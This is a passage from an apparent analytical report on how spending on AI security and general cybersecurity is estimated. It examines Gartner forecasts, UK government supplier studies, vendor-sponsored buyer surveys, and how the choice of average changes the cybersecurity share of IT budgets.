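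Lange and colleagues suggest using the budgets and staff numbers of national teams that respond to computer security incidents as another starting point for general cybersecurity. These figures would be fairly easy to compare across countries and, in theory, possible to obtain. But the same team may respond to both the theft of an AI model and an attack that locks a hospital's computers, so its budget would not show what the country spends on AI security.

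Governments keep some spending secret. The US government publishes yearly totals for its intelligence budgets but withholds nearly all the detail, saying that its release could harm national security. Intelligence agencies and armed forces have strong reasons to protect the AI they use, so the undisclosed spending on AI security could be large. Treating it as zero will underestimate government spending, especially for the countries with the largest secret programmes.

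Government AI institutes seem to be an exception because their budgets are public. In 2023 the UK government announced £100 million in initial funding for the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. For fiscal 2024, the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for an AI safety institute at NIST, which the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The two amounts are not directly comparable because the British commitment was not tied to a single year, while the American amount was a limit for one year.

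Only part of either institute's work is AI security. The UK institute's study of data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute clearly qualifies, but its tests of whether models could help someone make a biological weapon are safety work. In 2025, the US centre compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. It tested how easily attackers could hijack agents built on the models, which is AI security, and how well the models resisted jailbreaks, which could count as security or safety. In the same evaluation, it also compared the models' performance, their cost and how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. The same staff may work on all of these, so splitting the budget would require records of their time. Without those records, an institute's total budget is only an upper limit on its AI security spending.

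## Direct estimates from sales and buyer surveys

Neither company accounts nor official statistics show what it costs to protect AI, so the direct estimates come from market studies. Research companies estimate suppliers' sales. The UK government has counted suppliers and asked some about their prices. Consultancies, investors and security companies have surveyed buyers about their budgets. Only the sales estimates produce a total, and it covers just part of the spending.

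### Gartner's forecast

Market sizing means estimating how much customers spend in a year on one type of product. An analyst can multiply the number of potential customers by the share who buy and the average price they pay per year. Suppose 3,000 banks are potential customers for a prompt-injection filter. If 40% of them buy one at an average of $50,000 a year, the market is worth $60 million a year. But if the analyst knows only that adoption is between 30% and 50% and the average price is between $35,000 and $65,000, the estimate ranges from $31.5 million to $97.5 million.

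The analyst can also add up sellers' revenue from the product. This avoids guessing at adoption, but large technology companies rarely publish separate sales figures for AI security, so the analyst has to estimate how much of their revenue comes from it.

The best-known estimate is from Gartner, which forecast in August 2026 that spending on securing AI would reach $2.8 billion that year, $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. The 2025 column in this table is calculated from Gartner's 2026 figures and the growth rate it gives for each.

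| Segment (millions of US dollars) | 2025, implied | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 279 | 508 | 851 |
| AI usage control | 232 | 433 | 749 |
| AI governance platforms | 155 | 275 | 462 |
| AI gateways | 139 | 251 | 429 |
| Other | 744 | 1,368 | 2,292 |
| Total | 1,549 | 2,835 | 4,783 |

AI application security protects software built on models, for example by screening what users send to a chatbot. AI usage control tracks which AI tools employees use and what data they enter. Governance platforms keep a record of a company's AI systems and check them against its policies and the law. A gateway sits between a company's software and the models it uses, so the company can filter and log all the traffic in one place.

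"Other" makes up 48% of Gartner's 2026 total, and Gartner's announcement doesn't explain what is in it. It is more than twice as big as AI application security, which Gartner calls the largest category. A strict definition of AI security would exclude governance platforms, which are only partly about security, and reduce the 2026 total to $2.56 billion. If nothing in "other" qualified either, the total would be $1.19 billion.

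An article that gives $2.8 billion as the market's size in 2025 has the wrong year. That figure is Gartner's forecast for 2026, made with four months of the year left. Gartner's growth rate of 83% puts 2025 at about $1.55 billion, and the growth rates for the five segments lead to the same total.

Besides staff time, Gartner's product market leaves out tools that companies build for themselves and the part of shared security costs that goes to protecting AI. These omissions could easily be larger than the market. Pentera's *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026), a survey of 300 security executives at large US companies, found that 75% protected AI with existing tools not designed for it, and only 11% had tools made specifically for AI.

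Canadian businesses' security spending gives a rough sense of how much the missing salaries and services might add. Statistics Canada reports that software made up about 26% of what these businesses spent on preventing and detecting incidents in 2023. If software had the same share of AI security spending, Gartner's $2.8 billion would imply a total of about $10.8 billion. The true share may well be different, but software sales, even if measured correctly, could be a small fraction of total spending.

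Product sales may also become harder to separate from other sales. Gartner expects large suppliers to keep their lead in governance platforms and gateways by adding AI features to products they already sell. It also expects large security companies to buy startups. *CISOs Have Budget for AI Security* (Storm, Bartus and Wang) gives the example of Cisco, which agreed in April 2026 to pay $400 million for Astrix, a startup that secures the identities agents use. The purchase price, like venture capital, isn't spending on AI security. Customers' payments to Astrix do count as spending, but they will be harder to identify if Cisco sells the product as part of a larger package.

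### Counting suppliers in the UK

The UK government began by counting suppliers and only then tried to estimate their sales. For its 2025 study, DSIT hired the research company Perspective Economics, which already had lists of about 2,200 cybersecurity firms and 3,700 AI firms. Only 144 firms appeared on both. The researchers studied how these firms described their products, then searched business databases and the web for others that used similar terms. The search gave them a long list of companies that might sell AI security, software security or both, which they narrowed down in stages:

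| Stage | Firms |
|---|---|
| Long list | 2,537 |
| Shortlist of possible AI security suppliers | 303 |
| Shortlisted firms with readable website text | 268 |
| Firms that clearly offered to protect AI | 108 |
| Firms that were also active in the UK | 66 |

The difficult stage was separating AI security, which DSIT calls "cyber for AI", from AI for cybersecurity, which it calls "AI for cyber". The researchers had a language model search the text of each firm's website for products or services designed to protect AI, such as defences for training data. People checked a sample of the results against the websites.

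This method measures what firms advertise, so it could count a consultancy that describes a service it has hardly ever sold. It could also miss a firm that tests chatbots for a few long-standing clients but never mentions the work online. The count also excludes firms whose websites the researchers couldn't read. If the 35 such firms on the shortlist were like the rest, about nine would have qualified, raising the count from 66 to 75.

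Of the 66 firms, DSIT describes 14 as specialists in AI security, including Mindgard, a Lancaster University spin-out that automates attacks on customers' models to find weaknesses. About 31, such as Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, are established security companies that have added an AI security product. The other 21 or so are consultancies and large technology companies, including Deloitte, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

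DSIT could estimate revenue only for the specialists, which together earned £68.6 million and employed the equivalent of 277 full-time staff. That revenue is about 0.5% of the £13.2 billion DSIT estimates for the whole UK cybersecurity sector. The £68.6 million doesn't include anything that Microsoft or Deloitte earned from protecting AI, which may well be more.

In its 2026 update, DSIT counted 111 suppliers, including 32 specialists. Some of the additional firms were probably already selling AI security a year earlier, since DSIT says better searching helped lengthen its overall list of cybersecurity firms. The number of suppliers is also a poor guide to sales. The 32 specialists earned £69.4 million, almost the same as the 14 specialists in the earlier study, although they had 417 staff instead of 277.

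### What share of security staff protect AI

DSIT also estimated the suppliers' headcount, which puts rough limits on AI security's share of the sector's workforce. In the 2025 study, the 66 firms had about 9,740 people in cybersecurity roles, out of 67,299 in the whole sector. DSIT could not determine how many of the 9,740 worked on protecting AI.

If all 277 people at the specialist firms worked on AI security and nobody at the other 52 firms did, the share would be 277 / 67,299, or about 0.4%. If all 9,740 worked on it full time, the share would be about 14.5%. Between these extremes, the answer depends on *p*, the fraction of security staff time that the 52 firms devote to protecting AI:

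share = (277 + *p* × 9,463) / 67,299

The 9,463 in the formula is 9,740 minus the 277 specialist staff. The same calculation with the 2026 figures uses 417 specialist staff, about 14,720 security staff at all 111 suppliers and 69,600 in the sector.

| Staff time spent on AI security at non-specialist firms (*p*) | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
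| All | 14.5% | 21.1% |

The 10% is only an illustration, but the true figure is unlikely to be near the top of the range, because that would mean every security employee at companies such as Darktrace had stopped protecting ordinary networks.

Even the two extremes assume that DSIT found every supplier and that everyone at a specialist firm, including any accountants and salespeople, works on AI security. They also assume that the sector total includes all the suppliers' security staff, which may not be quite true because the researchers looked for AI security firms outside DSIT's existing list of cybersecurity firms.

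The rise in the upper limit from 14.5% to 21.1% is not evidence that more people are protecting AI. DSIT warns that the extra security staff at these suppliers may not be in new jobs or in jobs related to AI. If a consultancy with 1,000 security staff advertised chatbot testing on its website and assigned two people to it, the upper limit would rise by about 1.4 percentage points, although those two people would be only 0.003% of the sector's workforce.

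All these percentages describe companies that sell security. A bank employee who spends all her time testing the bank's own chatbot is in neither the numerator nor the denominator. Applying the percentages to the budgets of banks or hospitals would therefore require the further assumption that buyers divide their security work between AI and everything else in the same way as suppliers.

### What suppliers charge

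A count of suppliers would be more useful alongside their prices and numbers of customers. DSIT collected prices in its survey of 50 AI security providers, published in July 2026. The research company Pye Tait Consulting interviewed the providers between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly by telephone. It asked them to name their most popular services and estimate what one client organisation paid for each in an average year.

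The survey covered 236 services from 48 providers. Clients paid nothing for 35% of the services and at least £50,000 a year for 37%. Prices were much lower in a parallel survey of ordinary software security providers, where only 7% of services cost £50,000 or more and 39% cost less than £5,000.

Free services make spending hard to measure because the client's accounts show no purchase of AI security. Some may be trials, since a few providers said they were still at the proof-of-concept stage, and others may be included in the price of a larger product.

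The survey used price bands to encourage providers to answer, and the top band, £50,000 or more, has no upper limit. A £50,000 test and a £5 million contract would both fall into it. Since 37% of the services are in this band, the average price across all the services must be at least £18,500, even if the rest were free. A maximum average can't be calculated from the survey.

These prices also can't provide a national total, because they are averages per customer and the published results don't give the number of customers for each service. If a provider offers a free scanning tool to 1,000 companies and sells a £50,000 test to two, the survey counts one free service and one expensive one. DSIT notes that many providers said there was no such thing as an average customer, because their prices depend on the client's size and the scope of the work.

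### What buyers report

Surveys of buyers could fill in much of what sales figures leave out, because buyers can know things that suppliers don't, such as how much time their own engineers spend checking training data. However, most existing surveys have questions about whether a budget exists or will grow, not how large it is.

The sponsors also tend to have something to sell. S&P Global 451 Research carried out the annual survey in Thales (2026) for Thales, which sells encryption and other data security products. Pentera sells software that tests companies' defences by attacking them. Storm, Bartus and Wang work for Felicis, a venture capital firm that has invested in Runlayer, one of the AI security startups their article mentions. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) and KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025) are from consultancies that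 advise companies on technology. ETR (2026) is from a market research company that sells its findings to investors and technology companies. These interests may affect which questions the sponsors ask and which answers they publicise, though they don't in themselves make the results wrong.

| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thales | 3,120 security and IT professionals in 20 countries | Whether they have a dedicated budget for AI security | 30% do, up from 20% a year earlier |
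| Pentera | 300 security executives at US companies with at least 3,000 employees | Whether they have a budget "specifically for the cybersecurity of your AI attack surface" | 1% have a separate budget line; 78% include it in a broader category |
| Storm and colleagues | 45 security leaders | Whether they have a dedicated "security for AI" budget, and its size | 78% do |
| BCG | 302 security leaders | How AI adoption will affect their total cybersecurity spending over three to five years | 49% expect faster growth for one or two years |
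| ETR | 517 technology leaders who focus on security | Whether they plan to spend more on protecting language models and generative AI | 59% do |
| KPMG, 2025 | US business leaders | Where they will allocate their generative AI budget | 67% chose cyber and data security |

KPMG publishes its survey every quarter. KPMG (2025) surveyed 130 leaders at US organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion for the edition before the one in the table.

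### Three answers to one question

Surveys by Thales, Pentera, and Storm and colleagues asked about dedicated budgets and found them at 30%, 1% and 78% of organisations, respectively. Chance can't explain differences this large. Even with only 45 respondents, a random sample would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, which would put the figure from Storm and colleagues between 66% and 90%.

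The different answer options probably explain part of the gap. Pentera let respondents say that they had a budget for AI security within a broader category, and 78% chose that answer. If a company had set aside $300,000 of its cloud security budget to protect its AI, its security chief could reasonably choose that answer, but could also say yes when asked whether the company has money dedicated to AI security. The samples also differ. Pentera surveyed only large American companies, while Thales included organisations in 20 countries, many with annual revenue below $1 billion. A venture capital firm that invests in security startups may also hear more from security chiefs who are looking for new products.

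The survey results differ on tools as well as budgets. Thales reports that organisations use an average of six tools to secure AI applications, and that 60% use five or more. Pentera found that only 11% had any tools made specifically for AI. Both results could be right, because Thales's respondents may have counted general security tools that also protect AI.

Thales is the only one of the three to report a change over time. The introduction to its report describes a 50% increase in the proportion of respondents allocating new security budgets to AI, which refers to a rise from 20% to 30% of respondents. This figure does not measure whether the amount spent rose. A company that moves $500,000 a year of existing AI security spending from its general budget to a separate line would join the 30% without spending any more. Another company could double its spending from the general budget without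 affecting the figure. Thales found that 53% of organisations were still paying for AI security from existing budgets.

### Priorities are not amounts

From one Thales survey to the next, the share of organisations with a dedicated AI security budget rose by half, but the share of respondents who ranked security for AI among their top three areas of security spending fell from 30% to 25%. In the earlier survey, 10% ranked it first, 13% second and 7% third (Cybersecurity Dive, 2025). In the later one, it came second out of 17 areas, behind cloud security, though only 7% ranked it first. Unless Thales changed its list of areas, the two measures can't both be good guides to how much organisations spend.

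Even AI security's second place depends on how the votes are counted. Identity and access management, which covers login systems and permissions, received more first-place votes (300 to 227) but came third overall because fewer respondents ranked it second or third.

News reports have treated the ranking as a measure of actual spending. Cybersecurity Dive described AI security as the largest security expense for some respondents to the 2025 survey. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mounting GenAI Cyber Risks Spur Investment in AI Security* (2025) called the same result a spending priority. A security chief might rank AI security first because it is the newest problem, even if the company spends ten times as much on firewalls.

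### Plans to spend more

BCG and ETR asked about changes in spending, but neither result gives an amount for AI security. BCG asked how AI adoption would affect the whole cybersecurity budget. A respondent might expect that budget to grow because the company needs to protect its AI agents, or because security suppliers charge more for products with AI features. BCG's accompanying article mentions both pressures. Another 18% of respondents expected AI adoption mainly to move money between categories, with little effect on the total. At those companies, AI security spending could rise sharply while the overall budget stayed the same.

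Pentera's results suggest that this kind of reallocation is already happening. In its survey, 78% of executives said that securing AI would increase their non-staff security spending in 2026, but only 66% expected the total of that spending to rise. Unless some answered inconsistently, at least 12% planned to spend less on something else.

ETR found that protecting language models and generative AI had overtaken cloud security as the area where the most organisations planned to increase spending. The ranking doesn't measure how large the increases will be. A company that raises its AI security budget from $10,000 to $20,000 counts as much as one that raises its cloud security budget from $5 million to $8 million.

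Spending plans can also be wrong. BCG reports that cybersecurity spending grew by 12% in 2025, although security leaders had expected 7%. Their forecasts for AI security are probably even less reliable, because they have less experience budgeting for it.

BCG asked what companies were already doing to protect AI, but its slides show that only 70 of the 302 respondents answered. Fewer than 20% of those 70, or at most 13 companies, were using tools to detect prompt injection. BCG also asked only whether companies used each protection, not what it cost.

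### When "AI" could mean either thing

Some survey questions don't separate AI security from AI for cybersecurity. Cybersecurity Dive reported KPMG's 67% as the share of business leaders who planned to spend money on protecting their AI models. KPMG says only that organisations will allocate their generative AI budgets to cyber and data security as one of the top areas, along with risk and compliance (52%) and operations (48%). A company that allocates part of that budget to operations is presumably using AI in its operations, so the 67% could likewise include companies that plan to use generative AI to analyse security alerts.

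KPMG's more recent *2026 Cybersecurity & Technology Risk Survey* (2026) comes closer to measuring AI security's share of the budget but has the same problem. Of the 310 security leaders surveyed at US organisations, 70% said they dedicate more than 11% of their cybersecurity budget to "AI-related initiatives", but that money may not all go to protecting AI. In the Gartner forecasts relayed by Software Strategies Blog, only about one dollar in eighteen of the combined AI and cybersecurity market goes to securing AI. Applying that split would reduce 11% of the budget to about 0.6%.

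ETR's announcement is similarly ambiguous. It reports that 54% of organisations are spending on "AI-related security tools" or plan to within six months. As evidence that adoption is still early, it adds that 39% have AI capabilities in fewer than a tenth of their security tools. The second figure covers AI used in security products, so it doesn't show how far organisations have got in protecting their own AI.

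### The one survey with amounts

Storm and colleagues asked how large the budgets were. Most of the dedicated budgets in their sample were between $100,000 and $1 million, and 18% of respondents had budgets of $1 million to $5 million. Security leaders are evidently willing to report their budgets in ranges, at least to an investor.

The bands are too wide to give a precise average. If both percentages are shares of all 45 respondents, 35 organisations had a dedicated budget, and eight of those had between $1 million and $5 million. If the other 27 were all in the lower band, the average across all 45, including the ten with no dedicated budget, could be anywhere from about $240,000 to $1.5 million.

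Even the lower figure looks high compared with Pentera's survey, in which companies spent an average of $2.48 million on all cybersecurity in 2025, excluding salaries. A budget of $1 million for AI security alone would equal 40% of that average. Storm and colleagues may have surveyed much larger organisations, or their respondents may have included salaries. Some may also have counted identity systems that protect far more than AI. Without the respondents' total security budgets, there is no way to tell which of these explains the difference, or what share of those budgets goes to AI security.

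## How the cybersecurity share of IT budgets is estimated

Analysts have much better figures for general cybersecurity than for AI security, and they usually express cybersecurity spending as a share of IT spending. This share is an organisation's cybersecurity spending divided by its total IT spending. A hospital that spends $20 million a year on IT, including $1.8 million on cybersecurity, has a share of 9%. A small clinic can compare its share with the hospital's, and an analyst can apply the percentage to other IT spending, including spending on AI.

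Published estimates of the average cybersecurity share of IT budgets range from about 4% to about 11%. Much of this range comes from differences in what is counted and how the average is calculated, though the share also varies by industry and country.

### What goes into each half

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) surveys organisations in critical sectors such as energy and health every year. *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025) defines IT spending and security spending in the same broad way. Both include hardware, software, employees, contractors and outsourced services, and both cover long-lasting purchases as well as running costs. The survey questions, which Philippou and colleagues print in a companion document, ask each organisation for both figures but accept either a budget or actual spending, so the answers mix planned and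 actual spending.

The *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025), which the US advisory firm IANS produced with the recruiting firm Artico Search, puts staff pay at 39% of the average security budget, making it the largest item, followed by software at 29% and outsourcing at 12%. A company with that mix that spends 10.9% of its IT budget on security would report only about 6.9% if it left security staff pay out of both the security budget and the IT total but still counted its other IT staff.

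Cloud services make security spending harder to measure. Suppose a company spends $500,000 a year guarding and monitoring its own server room, then moves to a cloud provider that includes the same protection in its fee. The whole fee counts as IT spending and the $500,000 no longer counts as security spending, so the security share of the company's IT budget falls even though its systems are just as safe. If the company also buys the provider's optional threat detection, the charge appears on the same invoice as the servers, and someone has to separate it out.

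Some security spending never passes through the security department. RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark 2026* (2026), a survey by the Retail & Hospitality Information Sharing and Analysis Center, an industry group, found that some security chiefs had passed costs such as compliance assessments to other parts of the business. One retailer's security chief described this as a saving, although the company still does the work. Hinton (2026), in *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink*, reports that 38% of organisations in IANS's 2026 survey pay for AI from IT, data or innovation budgets rather than the security budget. Another 38% mix it in with other security spending, and 24% track it separately within the security budget.

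The share also depends on whether the IT budget includes security. If a company spends $100 million on IT, including $10 million on security, security's share is 10%. But if the security department has a separate budget, a respondent may divide its $10 million by the IT department's $90 million and report 11.1%. In RH-ISAC's survey, 19% of security chiefs report to a business executive, such as the chief financial officer, instead of a technology executive, so separate budgets may be fairly common.

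Estimates differ in when they count equipment purchases. The research and consulting firm Avasant compares security spending with IT operational spending, which excludes the current year's capital purchases. The security figure in its *IT Security Making Up More of the IT Budget* (2025) includes depreciation on past purchases but excludes security equipment bought that year. Under Avasant's method, a company that buys $5 million of security hardware to last five years would report about $1 million of depreciation a year. If it answered ENISA's question literally, it would report $5 million in the first year and nothing for that hardware in the next four.

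### What the surveys find

IANS and Artico Search reported the best-known recent figure, an average share of 10.9% in 2025. This was the first fall in the series, after the average rose from 8.6% in 2020 to 11.9% in 2024. ENISA's surveys give a typical share of 9% for both 2023 and 2024. The 2023 figure comes from *NIS Investments 2024* (Drougkas, Komzaite and colleagues, 2024), the edition before that of Philippou and colleagues. RH-ISAC's average for retail and hospitality is much lower, at 5.8%.

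| Survey | Respondents | Spending year | Average used | Share of IT spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IANS | 587 security chiefs, 88% in the US | 2025 | Mean | 10.9% |
| Drougkas and colleagues | 1,350 organisations, 50 in each EU country | 2023 | Median (mean) | 9.0% (9.6%) |
| Philippou and colleagues | 1,080 organisations in all EU countries | 2024 | Median | 9% |
| RH-ISAC | 201 retail and hospitality security chiefs | 2025 | Mean, without the highest answers | 5.8% |

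The two surveys cover different kinds of companies. About 42% of the IANS respondents work in finance or technology, and only 6% in retail and hospitality. A bank has more to lose from a break-in than a restaurant chain does, so part of the gap between 10.9% and 5.8% reflects a real difference in spending. IANS worked on both surveys, so they are less likely to define a security budget in very different ways.

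All the surveys also over-represent organisations that take an interest in security. RH-ISAC received responses from 193 of its 335 members but only 8 of the 300 non-members it invited. IANS recruits partly from the previous year's respondents. ENISA's survey is voluntary and concentrates on large organisations, which made up 83% of its sample for 2024. A firm with no security budget and nobody in charge of security would be unlikely to appear in any of these surveys.

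A change of sample can shift the estimated share. ENISA's median rose from 7.1% for 2022 to 9.0% for 2023, the highest the agency had recorded. Over the same period, the EU was extending its cybersecurity rules to new sectors, and ENISA added those sectors to its survey. Three of them (IT service management, space and waste water) were among the five sectors with the highest shares. Drougkas and colleagues suggest that these additions may explain the increase. Some organisations probably did raise their share, but the median can't show how many.

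Other benchmarks are lower than ENISA's. Avasant puts security at about 7% of IT operational spending, up from about 2% a decade earlier. Drougkas and colleagues also quote Gartner averages for 2023: 5.5% worldwide, 5.6% in the EU, 6.7% in North America and 6.1% in Asia Pacific. The EU average is four points below the 9.6% that their own survey found for the same year, even though three of the report's six authors worked for Gartner. ENISA surveyed only critical sectors and manufacturing, which may explain some of the difference. The Gartner figures come from two separate products that may use different samples, which could explain why all three regional averages are above the worldwide one.

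IANS released a 2026 edition in September. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a survey of 500 US security executives in which software rose from 29% to 35% of the security budget. Hinton reports that budgets grew by 5% on average. Neither article gives a new share of IT spending, so quoting 10.9% as a finding for 2026 would be a mistake. RH-ISAC's 2026 edition also describes 2025 budgets, because the group ran the survey in December 2025.

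### Three averages from the same three firms

Even with perfect answers, a survey could report several different shares. Take a small consultancy, a mid-sized manufacturer and a large bank:

| Firm | IT spending | Security spending | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | $1 million | $0.2 million | 20% |
| Manufacturer | $10 million | $0.9 million | 9% |
| Bank | $100 million | $4 million | 4% |
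| Total | $111 million | $5.1 million | 4.6% |

The mean of the three shares is (20% + 9% + 4%) / 3 = 11%. The median, or middle value, is 9%. The ratio of totals is $5.1 million / $111 million, or 4.6%. All three are correct, but the mean gives the consultancy as much weight as the bank, while the ratio of totals weights each firm by its IT budget and so mostly reflects the bank.

A security chief who wants to know what similar firms do can use the mean, but the median is better because one firm with an unusual budget has little effect on it. An economist who wants to estimate a country's security spending from its IT spending needs the ratio of totals. For example, multiplying the three firms' combined IT spending of $111 million by the mean would give $12.2 million, more than twice what they spend on security.

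The same gap appears in ENISA's data. The organisations that Drougkas and colleagues surveyed spent an average of €6.7 million on security and €98.5 million on IT in 2023. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 6.8%, which is the ratio of totals if the same organisations answered both questions. This ratio is well below the median share of 9.0% and the mean share of 9.6%, so the biggest IT spenders in the sample must tend to have lower shares.

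The choice of average can even change the direction of a trend. Philippou and colleagues report average 2024 spending of €6.9 million on security and €94.6 million on IT, so the ratio of totals was 7.3%. Between 2023 and 2024, that ratio rose by half a percentage point, the median share stayed at 9% and the mean share, they report, dropped slightly. Median spending rose from €1.4 million to €1.5 million for security and from €15 million to €20 million for IT, so dividing the medians would show a fall from 9.3% to 7.5%. Those percentages aren't meaningful shares, because the organisation with the median IT budget may not be the one with the median security budget.

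Public summaries often present the median organisation's share as a share of total spending. ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2*, a news item about the 2024 edition, says information security "now represents 9% of EU IT investments", but 9% is the median organisation's share. Even the 6.8% would be a poor estimate for the whole EU, because ENISA surveyed 50 organisations each in Malta and Germany, although Germany's economy is far larger.

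The kind of average matters more if large and small organisations have different shares. Avasant finds little difference, with 6.3% at small organisations, 7.1% at midsize ones, 7.0% at large ones and 6.9% at very large ones, so the mean and the ratio of totals would be nearly equal in such a sample. Security spending as a share of revenue varies much more with size. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports that IANS found security budgets of about $1 million at companies with revenue of $100 million or less, and of more than $30 million at companies with revenue above $10 billion. That is at least 1% of revenue for the small companies, but 0.3% for a company that spends $30 million on security and has revenue of $10 billion. Avasant's and IANS's results could both be right if small companies also spend a larger share of their revenue on IT.

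### RH-ISAC's figures don't multiply

On average, RH-ISAC's respondents put IT spending at 3.9% of revenue, security spending at 0.75% of revenue, and security at 5.8% of the IT budget. But 0.75% divided by 3.9% is about 19%, more than three times the 5.8% they reported directly. For a retailer with revenue of $1 billion, the first two figures imply $39 million of IT spending and $7.5 million of security spending, but 5.8% of that IT budget is only $2.3 million. The mismatch was almost as large the year before, when 0.57% and 3.2% implied 18% and respondents directly reported 5.7%. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* repeats the three 2025 figures without comment.

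RH-ISAC explains the discrepancy in a footnote. Respondents may have estimated their answers, and they chose from brackets such as "4%–5%" instead of giving exact figures. RH-ISAC used the midpoint of each bracket to calculate averages. The top bracket, "10%+", has no midpoint, so RH-ISAC left out everyone who chose it, both for IT as a share of revenue and for security as a share of IT. RH-ISAC describes the results as "directionally indicative".

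RH-ISAC also publishes how many respondents chose each bracket, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the gap the missing bracket explains. For security as a share of IT, 19% of respondents chose "10%+". If they spend 15% on average, including them raises the mean from 5.8% to 7.5%. If they spend 20%, it rises to 8.4%. They would have to spend about 77% of their IT budgets on security, on average, to raise the mean to 19%, which is not believable. For IT as a share of revenue, 8% of respondents answered above 10%. Including them at 15% raises average IT spending to about 4.8% of revenue and lowers the implied security share of IT from 19% to just under 16%. The two estimates are then closer but still differ by a factor of two.

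Some of the rest may have a cause the footnote doesn't mention. Dividing one average by another gives extra weight to companies that spend a larger share of their revenue on IT. Suppose a grocer spends 1% of its revenue on IT and 0.05% on security, a share of 5%, while an online shop spends 9% on IT and 1.8% on security, a share of 20%. Their mean share is 12.5%. But average security spending is 0.925% of revenue and average IT spending is 5%, and dividing these gives 18.5%, so the figures can disagree even if both companies answer all three questions accurately.

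Nobody can separate this effect from bad guesses without the individual answers, but the median answers look fairly consistent. The median respondent put security spending between 0% and 0.5% of revenue and IT spending at 3%. Using the midpoint of 0.25%, security's share of IT spending is about 8%, close to the 6–7% bracket that the median respondent chose when asked directly. A minority with high security spending relative to revenue therefore raises the 19% figure considerably, and it shouldn't be used as an estimate of a typical retailer's share.

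Leaving out the top bracket also affects the trend, because a company that moves into it drops out of the average. The proportion of respondents in the "10%+" bracket grew from 15% to 19%. The average without them rose from 5.7% to 5.8%, and RH-ISAC concludes that security's share of IT stayed roughly stable. If the companies in that bracket spent 15% in both years, the mean including them rose from 7.0% to 7.5%, half a point instead of a tenth.

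### Dividing one worldwide total by another

An analyst can avoid surveys by dividing worldwide security spending by worldwide IT spending. Gartner forecasts both. Upadhyay and colleagues projected $244 billion for information security in 2026, slightly more than the $240 billion that Gartner (2025) had forecast two months earlier. For IT as a whole, the security blog CYBERDUDEBIVASH (2025) relays a Gartner forecast of more than $6.08 trillion. The share is then:

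$244 billion / $6,080 billion = 4.0%

The IT total in the denominator is a second-hand figure, but this is a minor weakness. If the total were 10% too low or too high, the share would be between 3.6% and 4.5%, still below every survey estimate. Both forecasts date from late 2025, and any later increase in the IT total would lower the share unless the security total grew as fast.

The two totals cover different buyers. Gartner's IT spending total includes the phones and phone contracts that households buy, and households spend very little on security in comparison. If, for illustration, $2 trillion of that total fell outside organisations' IT budgets, security spending would be 6.0% of the remaining $4.08 trillion. Household spending alone could explain a large part of the gap.

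Cloud computing inflates the denominator further. When a cloud company buys servers and rents them to a bank, Gartner's IT total includes both the servers and the rent, but the bank's answer to a survey includes only the rent. This matters more as cloud companies buy more servers for AI, because each purchase adds to worldwide IT spending immediately, while customers pay most of the rent later.

Leaving out staff salaries has a limited effect on Gartner's security share because it reduces both security and IT spending. Gartner divides its security total into software, services and network security, with no line for an organisation's own staff, who account for 39% of security budgets in the IANS survey. Its IT total also rests mainly on suppliers' sales, so it leaves out the pay of programmers and system administrators. Excluding salaries lowers the share only if they make up more of security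 spending than of IT spending. If they were 39% of security spending and 30% of IT spending, removing them from both would lower a share of 10.9% to 9.5%.

Part of the difference also comes from the kind of average used. Gartner's 4.0% is a ratio of totals, so the fairest comparison in the ENISA data is with 7.3%, not 9%. And the worldwide figures include the many small firms that buy computers but almost no security, while surveys of security chiefs never reach those firms.

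The 4.0% has a clear advantage for estimating spending in dollars because its numerator and denominator are both totals. But it works only with a denominator like Gartner's. Applying it to a bank's IT budget would probably give too low a figure, because Gartner's total includes household phones and a bank's budget doesn't. Applying the 10.9% from IANS to Gartner's $6.08 trillion would give $663 billion, more than two and a half times Gartner's own figure for security.

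### How the share can fall while spending rises

In 2025, the average IANS respondent's security budget grew by 4%, yet the average share fell from 11.9% to 10.9%. Both can happen because the share also depends on IT spending:

new share = old share × (1 + security growth) / (1 + IT growth)

With the IANS figures, the equation is 10.9% = 11.9% × 1.04 / (1 + IT growth), so IT spending would have had to grow by about 13.5%. Rounding in the published figures alone widens this to between 12% and 15%, because the old share could be anywhere from 11.85% to 11.95%, the new share from 10.85% to 10.95%, and security growth from 3.5% to 4.5%.

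A bigger problem is that the formula applies to a single firm or to totals, whereas IANS publishes means of firms' answers. The mean share can fall without any firm changing its spending. Adding a fourth firm with a share of 3% to the consultancy, manufacturer and bank in the earlier example would lower the mean from 11% to 9%. IANS recruits new respondents each year, so the new respondents could account for some of the one-point fall.

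Another pair of IANS results suggests treating the 13.5% figure with caution. Security spending stayed at 0.69% of revenue on average, which implies that the two grew at the same rate. But when IANS asked security chiefs directly, 47% said that revenue had grown faster than their budgets and only 21% said the opposite. The average could have held steady because the 21% had large increases or because the sample changed. In either case, it doesn't describe what happened at most companies. The 13.5% is best read as a rough sign that IT spending grew considerably faster than security spending, not as a measurement of IT growth.

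IANS gives several reasons for the fall. Companies spent more on AI and cloud infrastructure, and they bought software they had put off in earlier years. Many security departments had also finished their big projects, such as new login systems, and now mostly pay to run them. The press release, *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report* (Hildreth, 2025), mentions only AI and cloud investment. IANS doesn't say how much of the extra IT spending went to AI, so the release makes AI's role sound more certain than the survey supports.

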